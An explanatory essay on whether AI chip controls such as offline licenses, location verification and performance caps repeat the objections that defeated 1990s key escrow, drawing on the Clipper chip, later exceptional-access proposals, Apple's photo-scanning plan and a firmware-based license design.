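# Designing AI chip controls to avoid the objections that defeated key escrow

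## What is the exceptional access critique, and why is it applied to AI chips?

Exceptional access is a capability that a company builds into a product so that a government can read protected data when it has legal authority. American officials asked for it in the 1990s, when encryption was spreading to ordinary telephones and computers and police feared losing their wiretaps. They asked again in 2014, and the British prime minister joined them in 2015. Both times, a group of cryptographers and security engineers responded with what is called the exceptional access critique, arguing that nobody knew how to build such a capability without making the product less safe for all its users.

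The exceptional access critique first concerned phone calls, email and messages. Since 2025 it has also been part of a dispute about AI chips, the data-center processors that companies use to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Some US lawmakers want these chips to carry features that limit their use or report on it, mainly to stop smuggling to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defense package. Nvidia argues that controls inside a chip repeat the mistake of the 1990s, but whether they do depends on what that mistake was.

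### The Clipper chip

The mistake, according to critics, was key escrow, which provides exceptional access by keeping copies of decryption keys with a third party. The Clinton administration's version was the Clipper chip, a voluntary encryption chip for telephones that the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) introduced on 16 April 1993. Each chip carried its own secret key. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) recounts that one share of that key went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury Department, so that neither could listen in alone. When two Clipper phones connected, they agreed on a temporary key for that call. Each chip then sent a short data field containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the chip's own key. A wiretap captured this field along with the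 encrypted speech. Agents with a court order would give the serial number to the two agencies, combine the shares they received, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the cipher and kept it classified.

Almost nobody outside the government liked the chip. Of the 320 public comments NIST received, two were favourable. AT&T was the only company to make a full product around the chip, a telephone attachment costing over $1,000. It did so after the government persuaded it to drop an earlier model with ordinary encryption. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist who worked at AT&T's Bell Labs at the time, tells that story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). In 1994 he found that a user could keep the chip's strong encryption while defeating the part that guaranteed government access, a discovery that Kehl and colleagues call the final death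 blow.

People often misremember the flaw Blaze found in the Clipper chip, which threatened police access rather than callers' security. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA whose rejoinder appears in *A history of backdoors* (2015), correctly pointed out that nothing in Blaze's paper questioned the security the chip gave its user. Blaze did not think the flaw decisive either. He thought escrow would have failed even with a sturdier chip, because the growing database of keys was so attractive to eavesdroppers and because Clipper required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. Revised schemes with private key holders also failed, and the government gave up around 2000. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four causes that scholars have proposed, including legal challenges and industry's fear for its growth abroad, and notes that little work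 has weighed them against each other. The security argument may therefore not have defeated escrow on its own. An AI chip mechanism could meet every technical objection and still fail because foreign customers will not buy it.

### What the critics argued in 1997 and 2015

In May 1997, eleven specialists set out the full technical case against exceptional access in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). The report covered what any scheme must contain to give police what they want, not the details of particular schemes. It identified two elements: a path to the unencrypted content that lies outside normal decryption and works without the user's knowledge, and a highly sensitive secret key, or collection of keys, that someone must protect for years. Federal rules at the time called for keys within two hours, day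 or night. In that time, a key holder would have to authenticate the officer, check the court order, find the right key and deliver it securely, in a country with more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies. Splitting the keys among several holders would lower some of the risk but cost much more, and would not change the basic requirements.

In July 2015, after the FBI's director and the British prime minister had called for access to encrypted phones and messages, the same eleven researchers and four more colleagues published *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Neither official had offered a design to examine, so the paper worked through two cases, a worldwide messaging app and a locked smartphone, and raised objections that people still cite. Each objection follows from a particular property of escrow and doesn't apply to a design that lacks it, so it is important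 to identify that property exactly.

One objection to key escrow is that it reverses good security practice. Well-designed systems now use forward secrecy, in which two devices agree on a fresh key for each session and delete it afterwards, so that someone who breaks in later cannot read earlier messages. Escrow rules out deleting the keys, because police may ask for last month's messages. Many systems also use one temporary key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so an outsider with a copy of the key can forge messages as well as read them. Both problems come from keeping a lasting secret that opens other people's data, and the objection doesn't apply where no such secret exists.

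The objection about complexity is harder to avoid. Every new feature can interact with the others and create a vulnerability, and access features have a poor record. When the NSA examined telephone switches that manufacturers had built to comply with wiretap law, it found security problems in every one submitted. Encryption deliberately weakened to meet the export rules of the 1990s was still causing vulnerabilities on the web two decades later. Escrow adds a function to code that has to be correct, and it needs an enormous number of parties to implement that function compatibly; Abelson and colleagues wrote of hundreds of thousands of developers. Only a handful of firms make AI chips, so the second problem is smaller, but chip controls still add a function, whether or not it touches anyone's data.

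Critics also objected that exceptional access creates targets for theft. If one organization's keys open everything, a thief who takes those keys can open everything too. Engineers normally protect secrets this valuable by storing them offline or dividing them among several people, but the demand for fast access rules out both. The critics could point to recent examples, including the theft of federal personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management and the 2011 theft from the security company RSA of the starting values for its customers' login tokens. Such a secret is dangerous because it controls many devices and must be kept ready for quick use. A key that controls a million devices but is taken out of a vault only twice a year poses a different risk from one that a duty officer uses every night.

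"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) suggested that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to exceptional access. It asked whether a British developer whose messaging app has users in China must give access to the Chinese police, which countries respect the rule of law enough to take part, and who decides. These questions arise because the product crosses borders while the authority to use the access is national, and any government can demand the access that another already has. They don't depend on encryption, so an American-controlled feature in a chip bought by a data center in another country raises them too.

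People with authorized access can misuse it without breaking in. The 1997 report discusses insiders who act from ideology, greed or fear of blackmail, and national agencies that might use their access to favour their own country's companies. A large-scale example was known by 2015. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, journalists and business and political leaders. Such misuse is possible because the access is discretionary, meaning that someone can decide on their own to use it, and the system responds in the same way to proper and improper orders.

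Secrecy makes these problems worse. In 2004 and 2005, unknown parties tapped about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through the lawful-interception feature of a telephone switch at Vodafone Greece. The company had never bought that feature. An upgrade had added it without the auditing tools that would have shown it in use. The tapping ran for ten months and was discovered only because some text messages were not delivered. Abelson and colleagues had warned in 1997 that covert access removes the first line of defense, the vigilance of the person with most to lose. In 2015 they added that a feature normally used in secret is difficult to test. Concealment from the owner is the property that designers of chip controls can most readily give up, because a limit on a chip works just as well when the owner knows about it, whereas a police wiretap is useless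 if the suspect does.

### Nvidia's version of the argument

The 2015 report likens guaranteeing government access to encrypted information to requiring that someone on the ground be able to control every airplane. According to the report, ground control might help with a hijacking, but it is so complex, costly and dangerous that nobody takes the idea seriously. The comparison also applies beyond data, because the danger comes from the power to command the airplane rather than from access to secrets, and Nvidia's case rests on that same danger.

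By August 2025, the White House and both houses of Congress had proposed that chip firms verify where their chips are, as BusinessWorld reported. A Chinese regulator had also just summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its products, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, responded that month by making the company's case in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In this debate, a kill switch is a feature that lets someone disable a chip remotely.

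In the strongest version of the argument, a built-in way to disable chips creates a single point of failure, whereas sound security relies on several layers of protection so that no one failure brings the system down. Anyone who steals or works out the command gains power over every machine that obeys it, and Nvidia's processors are used in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centers. The feature would also be permanent because it is in the hardware. Governments and industry hurried to remove the Spectre and Meltdown flaws after researchers found them in computer processors, so critics argue that it would be perverse to install a weakness on purpose. The 2015 report gives some independent support for the point about permanence, noting that repairing security faults in hardware already in use is expensive and often infeasible.

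The post also answers the objection that phones already have remote tracking and wiping, which people welcome. Reber wrote that those are optional software features that the phone's owner controls. Nvidia likewise supports software for diagnostics, monitoring and patching, provided that the customer knows and consents. Reber called a hardwired control that someone else operates "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The distinction is real, because a phone's owner can test the wiping feature, watch for its misuse and turn it off, safeguards that escrow critics said covert access destroys. Nvidia has since built location software on the same model as the phone features. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reports that customers install the software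 themselves and that data flows only one way, so Nvidia's servers cannot write anything back to the chip.

The argument has weaknesses, though. The post says Clipper's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the software, but the best-known flaw let a chip's own user evade government access. The post does not mention that this kind of flaw also matters for chip controls, because the person most likely to attack a control is the chip's owner. The post also objects to controls that work remotely and "without user knowledge and consent", but many proposals are neither remote nor secret. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* makes this point in defense of the bill of the same name. The bill proposes location checks, and its text disclaims any requirement for "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*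 suggests that Nvidia groups tracking with backdoors because both lead to the same loss of trust among overseas customers.

The standard of owner control is a deeper difficulty, because a feature that owners can switch off constrains only those who choose to leave it on. A smuggler, for example, would not install Nvidia's location software. A strict reading of the standard would rule out every mechanism that could enforce a rule against whoever holds the chip. Defenders of chip controls therefore have to argue that some features can constrain an owner without creating the dangers that made key escrow a bad idea.

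### What chips already do

Several of the proposals reuse security features that AI chips already have, including secure boot and remote attestation. Both involve firmware, the low-level software stored on a chip that controls how it starts and runs. The chip's maker signs each genuine firmware file with a signing key, a secret number that only the maker should hold. The chip carries a matching public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to produce one. In secure boot, the chip checks the firmware's signature at start-up and refuses to run the firmware if the signature is missing or invalid. Remote attestation lets a distant party make a similar check. The chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, and the other party verifies the signature before trusting the machine with anything valuable.

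These features protect customers, but they also create a concentrated target for attackers, even without a government request. Anyone who obtains a maker's signing key can write firmware that the maker's chips will accept. Similar attacks have already occurred in other software. Abelson and colleagues noted that the Stuxnet and Duqu 2 malware relied on code-signing keys issued to legitimate companies.

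The 1997 report distinguishes a stolen signing key from a stolen escrow key in its discussion of certification authorities, the organizations that vouch for people's public keys. If a thief takes an authority's secret key, the only direct damage is that the thief can forge certificates, whereas the theft of an escrow agent's keys may expose the secrets of every user it serves. The difference is smaller for chips, because a thief with the signing key could forge firmware that copies whatever the chip processes next. But the thief would have to install that firmware on each machine, and data the chip processed earlier stays unreadable if its keys have been deleted.

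### Reading, reporting and limiting

Most of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating three powers as one. Reading data means obtaining the content that a chip is processing, such as a company's training data, its model or its users' questions. Reporting a fact means disclosing one bounded statement about the chip or its work, for instance that it is in Japan or that it ran a particular firmware version. Limiting use means making the chip do less, or nothing, under certain conditions, which need not involve sending any information. Key escrow was entirely about reading data, whereas the chip proposals are about reporting facts and limiting use.

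The separation answers the forward secrecy objection, since a mechanism that decrypts nothing needs no lasting decryption key, but it does not answer the others. A limit that someone can trigger or withhold at will invites misuse just as escrow did, except that the victim loses the use of a machine instead of the privacy of a conversation. A reporting feature is safe only if the channel cannot carry more than the agreed fact, and someone has to check that it is engineered that way. The powers can also combine, as when a regulator refuses to renew permission for a chip that has reported the wrong location.

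The designs fall into six families:

- An offline license is a signed file that lets one chip do a set amount of work, with no network connection to the issuer.
- A performance cap is a limit on a chip's speed, or on its links to other chips, that the maker sets at manufacture and nobody authorizes afterwards.
- A workload proof is evidence that a computation kept to some rule, in a form that keeps the data and the model hidden.
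- Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is, most promisingly by timing its replies to signals, in the view of IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*.
- Measurement from outside looks for signs of a large training run, such as power use, without relying on the chip at all.
- Open firmware, which controls nothing by itself, is code that the maker publishes so that outsiders can examine what the chip's other mechanisms do.

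## Did limited or privacy-preserving designs ever answer the critique in encryption?

People who design chip controls hope that a narrower power will meet fewer objections than key escrow did. Cryptographers had the same hope for encryption from 1995 onwards. Some designs made government access expensive, so that police could read a few people's messages but not everyone's. Others tied access to a seized phone or a public record, and in 2021 Apple planned to check photos for one property without reading the rest. Most of these designs answer one or two of the objections to escrow, but only one reached customers, and it embarrassed its maker abroad.

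### Making access expensive

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, proposed partial key escrow at a NIST meeting in September 1995. His design left part of each key out of escrow because of the worry that the government might change. *Encapsulated Key Escrow* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1996) warns that under ordinary escrow, an untrustworthy new government could recover every user's key at once and start scanning everyone's email. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* (Denning, 1997) describes a version of Shamir's design in which an escrow agent holds 208 fixed bits of a 256-bit key, and the user's device picks the other 48 afresh for each session or file. Police with a court order obtain the 208 bits and find the other 48 by trying every possibility. A thief without the escrowed part would have to try every possible value of all 256 bits, which is far more than any computer can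 do.

Each bit has two possible values, so 48 unknown bits allow 2^48 combinations, or about 2.8 × 10^14. A computer that tests a billion combinations per second can try them all in about 78 hours, and on average it finds the right one in half that time. That wait is tolerable for one suspect's file, but trying every combination for each of a million files would take the same computer about 8,900 years.

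The limit depends on the speed of the computer, and each doubling of speed cancels one withheld bit. After ten doublings, which take twenty years if speed doubles every two, the full search for one file takes less than five minutes. A thousand such machines could then open a million files in little more than three days. Even in 1995 the search may have taken far less than 78 hours, because Denning's entry gives an estimate of one minute on special-purpose hardware, which implies almost five trillion trials a second. Designers can withhold more bits, but this strengthens only new messages, not those that someone has already recorded.

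Bellare and Goldwasser found other faults in partial escrow. The government could not check that the bits a user handed over were genuine. In some versions, it could also do the slow search before a court order released the escrowed bits, then decrypt everything as soon as it had them. For many ciphers, nobody knows whether exhaustive search is the fastest way to find the missing bits. They proposed instead to seal the whole key in a "time capsule", a puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to solve, and to divide the capsule among trustees so that nobody can start solving it until enough of them combine their pieces. This prevents the government from searching early, but a capsule sealed today still gets easier to open every year.

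Lotus sold a simpler scheme of this kind. American rules generally allowed companies to export encryption with keys of no more than 40 bits, which a growing number of attackers could break. *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (Kaufman, 1996) explains how the international edition of Lotus Notes, an office program, got around the limit. It used 64-bit keys, encrypted 24 of the bits with a public key that the US government supplied, and attached the result to the data. The government could decrypt those 24 bits, leaving 40 to search. At a billion trials a second, that search would take 18 minutes, while anyone else would need about 585 years to search all 64 bits. The receiving program would not decrypt the data if the attached field was missing or wrong.

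Foreign customers were therefore as safe from the US government as any legal export could make them, and much safer from other attackers. Many people objected anyway. *Lotus key breaking?* (Edwards 1996) quoted the campaign group VTW, which called the one government key embedded in every copy a single point of failure. The arrangement later drew bad press in Sweden and appeared in a European Commission report on Echelon, an American-led surveillance network. Kaufman (1999) complained on a mailing list that people kept rediscovering Lotus's own press release about the key as though it were a secret. This is an uncomfortable precedent for an American chip company. Lotus disclosed its mechanism and improved its customers' security, but it still lost some of their trust because the key belonged to the NSA.

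Ronald Rivest, who signed the 1997 report against key escrow, also helped design an alternative. In 1996 he and Mihir Bellare circulated a scheme that limits the share of messages a government can read, instead of the work needed to read each one. In *Translucent Cryptography* (Bellare and Rivest 1999), the government publishes a set of public keys, constructed so that it can know the matching private keys for only some of them, and anyone can check that they were constructed this way. The sender's program picks one of the public keys at random and uses it to encrypt a copy of the message's key. If the government can open *a* of the *m* published keys, it can read a fraction *p* = *a*/*m* of the messages, and the sender can't tell which ones. With *p* at 0.4, the government could read about 40 of every 100 conversations it wiretaps. Congress would choose *p*, and nobody would have to register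 a key with an escrow agent.

Bellare and Rivest acknowledged the weaknesses. A user can encrypt a message with a different program first, so that the messages the government decrypts contain only more encrypted text. When prosecutors present a decrypted message in court, the defendant learns one of the keys that the government can open and can avoid it in future. *p* can also rise. Stewart Baker, the former NSA lawyer, suggested to them, probably as a tease, that police should get 1% of messages without a warrant and another 20% if those looked suspicious. The compromise also pleased neither side. Dan Anderson (1999), a reader of the Cypherpunks mailing list, called it useless to users, whose messages might be decrypted at any time, and to police, who would probably miss the one call that mattered.

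In 2018 Charles Wright and Mayank Varia returned to the idea of using cost to limit decryption, in a design they called "crypto crumple zones". Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, a survey of these proposals, explains that each message's key contains a puzzle that anyone with enough computing power can solve. Wright and Varia wanted the first puzzle to cost hundreds of millions to billions of dollars to solve, which only a state could pay, and each message after that to cost between $1,000 and $1 million. They modelled part of the puzzle on the computation behind Bitcoin because its market price lets them predict the cost of solving it. Since cheaper computing erodes this limit too, Varia told Route Fifty (*Crypto crumpling could solve the encryption conundrum*, 2018) that designers should replace the first puzzle every year or two.

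Crumple zones remove the escrow agent and the key that a thief could steal or an insider could misuse. But they restrict access only by price, so a foreign intelligence service with enough money could read the same messages as the FBI. The scheme also doesn't require a warrant or notify anyone that a search has happened.

### Requiring the phone in hand

Locked phones allow a different kind of limit, because police have to seize each phone before they can open it. Police can intercept messages from far away, but nobody can quietly seize a million phones. In 2016 the security researcher Matt Tait suggested that each phone carry a packet of information that police, once they had the phone, could bring to Apple, where a special vault would use it to decrypt the phone. Replying in *Exceptional Access* for the group that had written the 2015 report, Landau (2016) argued that anyone using the vault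 could open any phone they held, so foreign states would try to coerce a technician, and a government might force Apple to hand over a vault. China might also insist on its own vault for phones sold there.

Ray Ozzie, the creator of Lotus Notes, developed a similar idea called CLEAR, which became widely known in 2018. Each phone encrypts the secret that unlocks it with the manufacturer's public key and stores the result in its own memory. This is called self-escrow. Police who seize the phone make it display the encrypted secret as a QR code, which they send to the manufacturer. The manufacturer decrypts the secret and returns it. Nobody has to guard a database of millions of keys, and anyone who steals the manufacturer's private key still needs the phone.

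Monteiro recounts that the cryptographer Eran Tromer found an attack on CLEAR when he first saw the design. A criminal steals a victim's phone, copies its QR code to a decoy phone and lets the police seize the decoy. The police obtain the victim's unlock code and type it into the decoy, which sends it to the criminal. The attack works because nothing in CLEAR proves that a QR code belongs to the phone displaying it. Chip mechanisms face the same problem, since a report about a chip is worthless if another machine can supply it.

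The computer scientist Stefan Savage published a more careful version the same year. In his design, police have to hold the phone for a set period before the mechanism works, so nobody can unlock it while the owner looks away for a few minutes. The phone shows a notice when it starts up after an unlock attempt. The manufacturer has to cooperate each time, which Savage regarded as an outside check on the police.

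Critics then focused on the manufacturer's key. Savage compared it to the key that already signs a phone's software updates, which companies manage to protect. Matthew Green, a cryptographer and co-author of the 2015 report, answered that a company might use its update key once a month, whereas police requests would arrive all day. Frequent use means more staff need access to the key. The FBI had claimed to hold about 7,500 phones it couldn't open, a figure it later cut to between 1,000 and 2,000. A 2018 National Academies report added that a stolen unlock key opens a phone immediately, while a stolen update key only lets a thief attempt an attack. Savage proposed requiring several people to approve each use of the key and having the system record it. Varia suggested handling police requests on the same schedule as software updates, which Monteiro thinks would weaken Green's objection.

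### Making access public

*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) proposed a scheme that removes the manufacturer from the decision to unlock a phone. Each phone secretly picks strangers' phones at random as its delegates. To unlock a phone, police first need approval from a group of custodians, such as courts, universities and civil rights organizations, who can together reveal which phones are its delegates. Officers then have to find enough of those phones in person and get an electronic signature from each.

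A police force could do this for a serious crime but not for a whole city, and several members of the public would learn of each unlocking. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler call this a social cost, and faster computers do not reduce it. They accept that the scheme needs a country with some independent institutions. It fails if the police can secretly coerce all the custodians, or routinely silence the people whose phones they have to visit.

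Messages in transit are harder, because police don't have to seize anything to collect them. In 2021 Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer proposed what they called an abuse-resistant law enforcement access system. Monteiro describes it as adding a second form of encryption to each message, which police can undo only with a judge's authorization and cryptographic proof that a notice of the interception has appeared in a public ledger. Because the cryptography enforces publication, officials can't skip it as they might skip a reporting rule. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (2021) proposes a similar log in which each entry can target only one device, so anyone can count the devices under surveillance. A board checks each entry against a warrant.

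A compulsory log would supply the audit trail that was missing in the Greek wiretapping case. It would show how often officials use their access, but it would restrain only a government that cares about being seen to overuse it. A corrupt judge and a corrupt officer could still collude, which is why Green and his colleagues called their system abuse-resistant rather than abuse-proof.

### Apple's plan to check photos on the phone

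All these designs let the government read something in full. Apple's plan of August 2021 was instead meant to tell Apple only whether a user's photos included known images of child sexual abuse. It is the closest precedent for a chip that reports one fact about its work. A program on the phone called NeuralHash would compute a short fingerprint of each photo bound for iCloud, Apple's storage service, and compare it with the fingerprints of known images. Apple would learn nothing until an account reached a threshold, initially 30 matches. A second program on Apple's servers would then check the matches, and a human reviewer would check them after that.

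Apple argued that its planned method would reveal less than those of other companies, which scanned photos on their own servers and so stored them in a form that employees, police and thieves could read. Apple also published assessments by three outside experts. One was Bellare, the co-designer of translucent cryptography, who found that the method respected users' privacy while still detecting offenders. Another, David Forsyth, said it preserved privacy better than any other approach he knew.

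Fourteen specialists replied in a report called "Bugs in Our Pockets". Eleven of them, including Rivest, had signed the 2015 report. They noted that within 48 hours of NeuralHash's code being published, researchers had produced images that falsely matched and had imperceptibly altered others to escape detection. Apple said it had expected false matches and that its second check would catch them. The report also warned that a scanner on every phone would give attackers a new way in. But as Monteiro points out, it never claimed that Apple's plan was less private than scanning on servers.

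Critics objected mainly to the power to search itself. A wiretap has a target and a warrant, but Apple's program would have constantly searched the pictures of everyone using iCloud Photos, without suspicion. It would also have made searching cheap, and the same program could have searched for any other set of fingerprints. Apple could also have changed the threshold. The report called the plan "far more insidious" than key escrow. Apple abandoned it and later introduced end-to-end encryption for iCloud, which lets only the user's own devices read the data.

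This dispute matters for any mechanism that lets a verifier ask a question about hidden data. The cryptography can guarantee that the verifier learns only the answer, but not that the question will stay the same. That depends on who can change the question and whether the device's owner would find out.

### What survived, and what changes for chips

The objection that keys could be stolen was the easiest to weaken. Crumple zones leave no key to steal, and self-escrow makes a stolen key much less useful. Public ledgers do much to prevent secret misuse. But no design made the product simpler, and the more careful ones added the most complexity, since Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler's scheme needs secure hardware in every phone and a network of institutions. Jurisdiction also remained a problem. Bellare and Rivest expected translucent cryptography to do no better abroad than key escrow, and Servan-Schreiber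 and Wheeler acknowledged that their scheme could raise new legal questions about which country has authority over a locked phone.

Of these designs, only Lotus's scheme went into use. Monteiro reports that researchers on both sides, including Savage, agree that no proposal is ready for billions of phones. He also doubts that a technically perfect one would settle the argument, because it would still build a means of access into the phones of people who aren't suspected of anything, and the reaction to Apple supports his doubt.

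Controls on computing power start from a better position in several respects. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) explains that end-to-end encryption promises that outsiders learn nothing about a message, not even whether it contains a particular word. Checking a single property therefore breaks the promise, even if the check hides everything else. A cap on a chip's speed reveals nothing about the data, and a data center's customers may not mind if a regulator learns which country the chips are in. The chips' owners are mostly companies, so a rule that covers all of them is closer to an inspection regime than to searching the general public.

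Police want a phone opened immediately, but a licensor can decide months in advance what a chip may do. It could therefore keep its signing key offline and use it on a fixed schedule, much as Varia suggested for phones. Chip restrictions are also harder to evade than translucent cryptography, which a user can defeat just by encrypting a message twice. The owner of a restricted chip has to break the restriction, buy other chips or find a more efficient way to do the work.

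Physical possession, however, works against chip controls. Ozzie and Savage could treat it as a safeguard because the person they were protecting normally has the phone, and an attacker, such as a thief or a police technician, has to take it. With an AI chip, the rule restrains the owner, so the chip's secure hardware has to withstand someone who has it from the first day and can work on it for years, in a laboratory if they can afford one.

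## Can an expiring license control a chip without giving anyone access to it?

The offline license comes closer than the other designs to what Nvidia calls a kill switch, because a chip that needs a license stops when the license runs out. It is also the clearest example of a way to limit a chip without reading anything on it. The licensor, which may be a regulator or a company, signs a license file, the owner loads it onto the chip, and the chip counts down the work the license allows.

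Two think tanks proposed expiring licenses for AI chips in January 2024. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND were looking for technical features that might let companies export chips that the rules would otherwise block. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-center chip. The module would let the chip run only if it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current license. CNAS held that the design would not require secret monitoring or insecure "back doors".

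*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of the RAND scheme: a license that sets the allowance, a meter that counts use, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when no valid license remains. If the meter counts arithmetic, the license limits all heavy computation, whereas if it counts traffic between chips, the license limits only work spread over many chips, such as a large training run. AI chips already have such counters to help programmers find bottlenecks, but users can reset them, and a license meter has to be one that users cannot alter.

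### Petrie's firmware design

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that a maker might deliver as an update to chips it has already sold. Each license contains a device ID, which names the chip, a license number, and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip counts them and because they track running time, which is easy to write rules about. The design works as follows:

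1. The chip starts, and secure boot checks that the maker signed its firmware. The regulator's public key sits inside that firmware, so nobody can substitute another key without the maker's signature.
2. The firmware looks in permanent memory for a license and tests it. The device ID must match the chip, the license number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for example), and the signature must be valid.
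3. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message asking for one and refuses to compute.
4. If a license passes, the chip permanently records its number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The chip then runs normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and looks for another license.

None of these steps involves the owner's data or model. To get licenses, the owner sends the regulator a list of device IDs, which could be emailed even if the chips have no network connection. The regulator may also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for, but it learns only what the owner tells it. The owner also knows that the mechanism exists and can see how much allowance is left, so the objection that escrow works in secret does not apply.

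Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles, which last about 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz but 9.6 days at 1.2 GHz, because the license limits cycles rather than time. Unused licenses don't expire, so an owner who expects to be refused more can stockpile them. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand remote attestation that earlier licenses have run before it issues more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a tamper-resistant clock inside the chip so that licenses lapse on a fixed day. The clock would need a battery to keep time while the chip is off, and protection against an owner trying to slow it down.

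### Quick revocation and scarce memory

A regulator stops a chip by not issuing its next license, so shorter licenses let the regulator act sooner. But each used license has to leave a permanent mark, or the owner could use it again. The most secure place for these marks is in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can burn but never restore. The chip counts licenses by burning one fuse for each. Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of fuses to spare.

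The average license must therefore last at least the chip's working life divided by the number of marks. Five years is 1,826 days, so 100 marks require licenses that average at least about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10^15 cycles at 1.7 GHz.

| Used-license marks | Average license over five years |
|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
| 268 | 6.8 days (Petrie's example) |
| 1,826 | 1 day |

With 18-day licenses, a chip keeps running for up to 18 days after its owner loses approval, and for about nine on average. Petrie would ideally let chips store several licenses so that work does not stop unnecessarily, but keeping three licenses in reserve would raise the maximum to 73 days.

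Whether that is too slow depends on the license's purpose. A chip built to last five years is a poor investment for a smuggler who can use it for only 18 days, but a government trying to halt a dangerous training run might not be able to wait that long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the second purpose when it calls offline licensing a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies.

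Restarts make the shortage worse. In Petrie's minimal design, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its license, so it has to burn another mark when it starts again. A chip that restarts once a week would use up 100 marks in less than two years. After that, it could not accept a new license without becoming able to accept old ones too. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the meter's value to protected memory about once an hour and storing a little electricity for a final save if the power fails. This requires memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner cannot.

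Petrie also proposes a design without the marks. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a new random number, and the regulator signs a reply that is valid only for that number. Old replies don't work for new requests, so the chip doesn't need to keep a record of them. However, the chip needs a new reply from the regulator every time it restarts.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design for future chips that uses random numbers. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, are spread across the processor. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as routing data left or right, and stops when its allowance reaches zero. Every block generates its own random number and needs its own license. Petrie also describes blocks that count with one-time fuses instead of using random numbers, and estimates that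 daily licenses over five years would require 2,000 fuses per block. The memory shortage therefore affects existing chips, but a chipmaker could remove it in a new generation.

### What the chip has to protect

A license check is only as secure as the chip's protections against tampering by its owner. First, the chip needs rollback protection. Older firmware without the check still carries the maker's valid signature, so the chip must store a minimum acceptable version that can only increase, or the owner could reinstall the old firmware. The chip also needs a device ID that nobody can change, or one license could serve thousands of chips. The record of used licenses and the usage meter must also resist tampering.

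Petrie inferred from a public Nvidia document that the H100 already has secure boot and rollback protection, and therefore some secure permanent memory. The document does not show how much of that memory is free. Petrie estimated that, with these features in place, a proof of concept of the firmware design could take three months and a sturdier version six.

The design would also have known weaknesses. If the maker signs a flawed firmware version, every chip stays exposed until it moves past that version. Someone with physical access might also interfere with the meter or the part that halts the chip. Petrie concedes that firmware alone cannot stop such attacks, but expects them to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is a reasonable defense against a trafficking ring but a weaker one against a state. CNAS likewise warned that commercial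 security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who holds the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate protection.

Chips already in use are a simpler problem, because their owners have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Honest companies would probably comply, and rollback protection would then keep the license check in place if someone later stole or resold the chips. Chips that smugglers already hold would never get the update.

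### Stealing the licensor's key

Under offline licensing, whoever can sign a license decides which chips run. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents that includes offline licenses, calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority". The key is the kind of concentrated target that critics of escrow warned about, but a thief could use it to authorize chips, not to decrypt people's communications as with stolen escrow keys.

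Someone who steals an escrow key can read other people's data, including old messages. A stolen license-signing key doesn't expose the models or data on anyone's chips, but it lets the thief write licenses for any chip that trusts the key, so smuggled chips can run and the rule fails. The thief also can't use the key to shut chips down, because a signed message in Petrie's firmware design can only add to a chip's allowance, not order it to stop.

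The loss therefore falls on the rule-maker and anyone the rule was meant to protect, not on the chip's owner. For owners, the greater danger is that someone destroys the key. If every copy were gone, all the chips that depend on it would stop working as their licenses ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, in hardware security modules, which are devices that sign with a key without releasing it. Each backup makes it less likely that the key is permanently lost, but adds a place from which someone might steal it.

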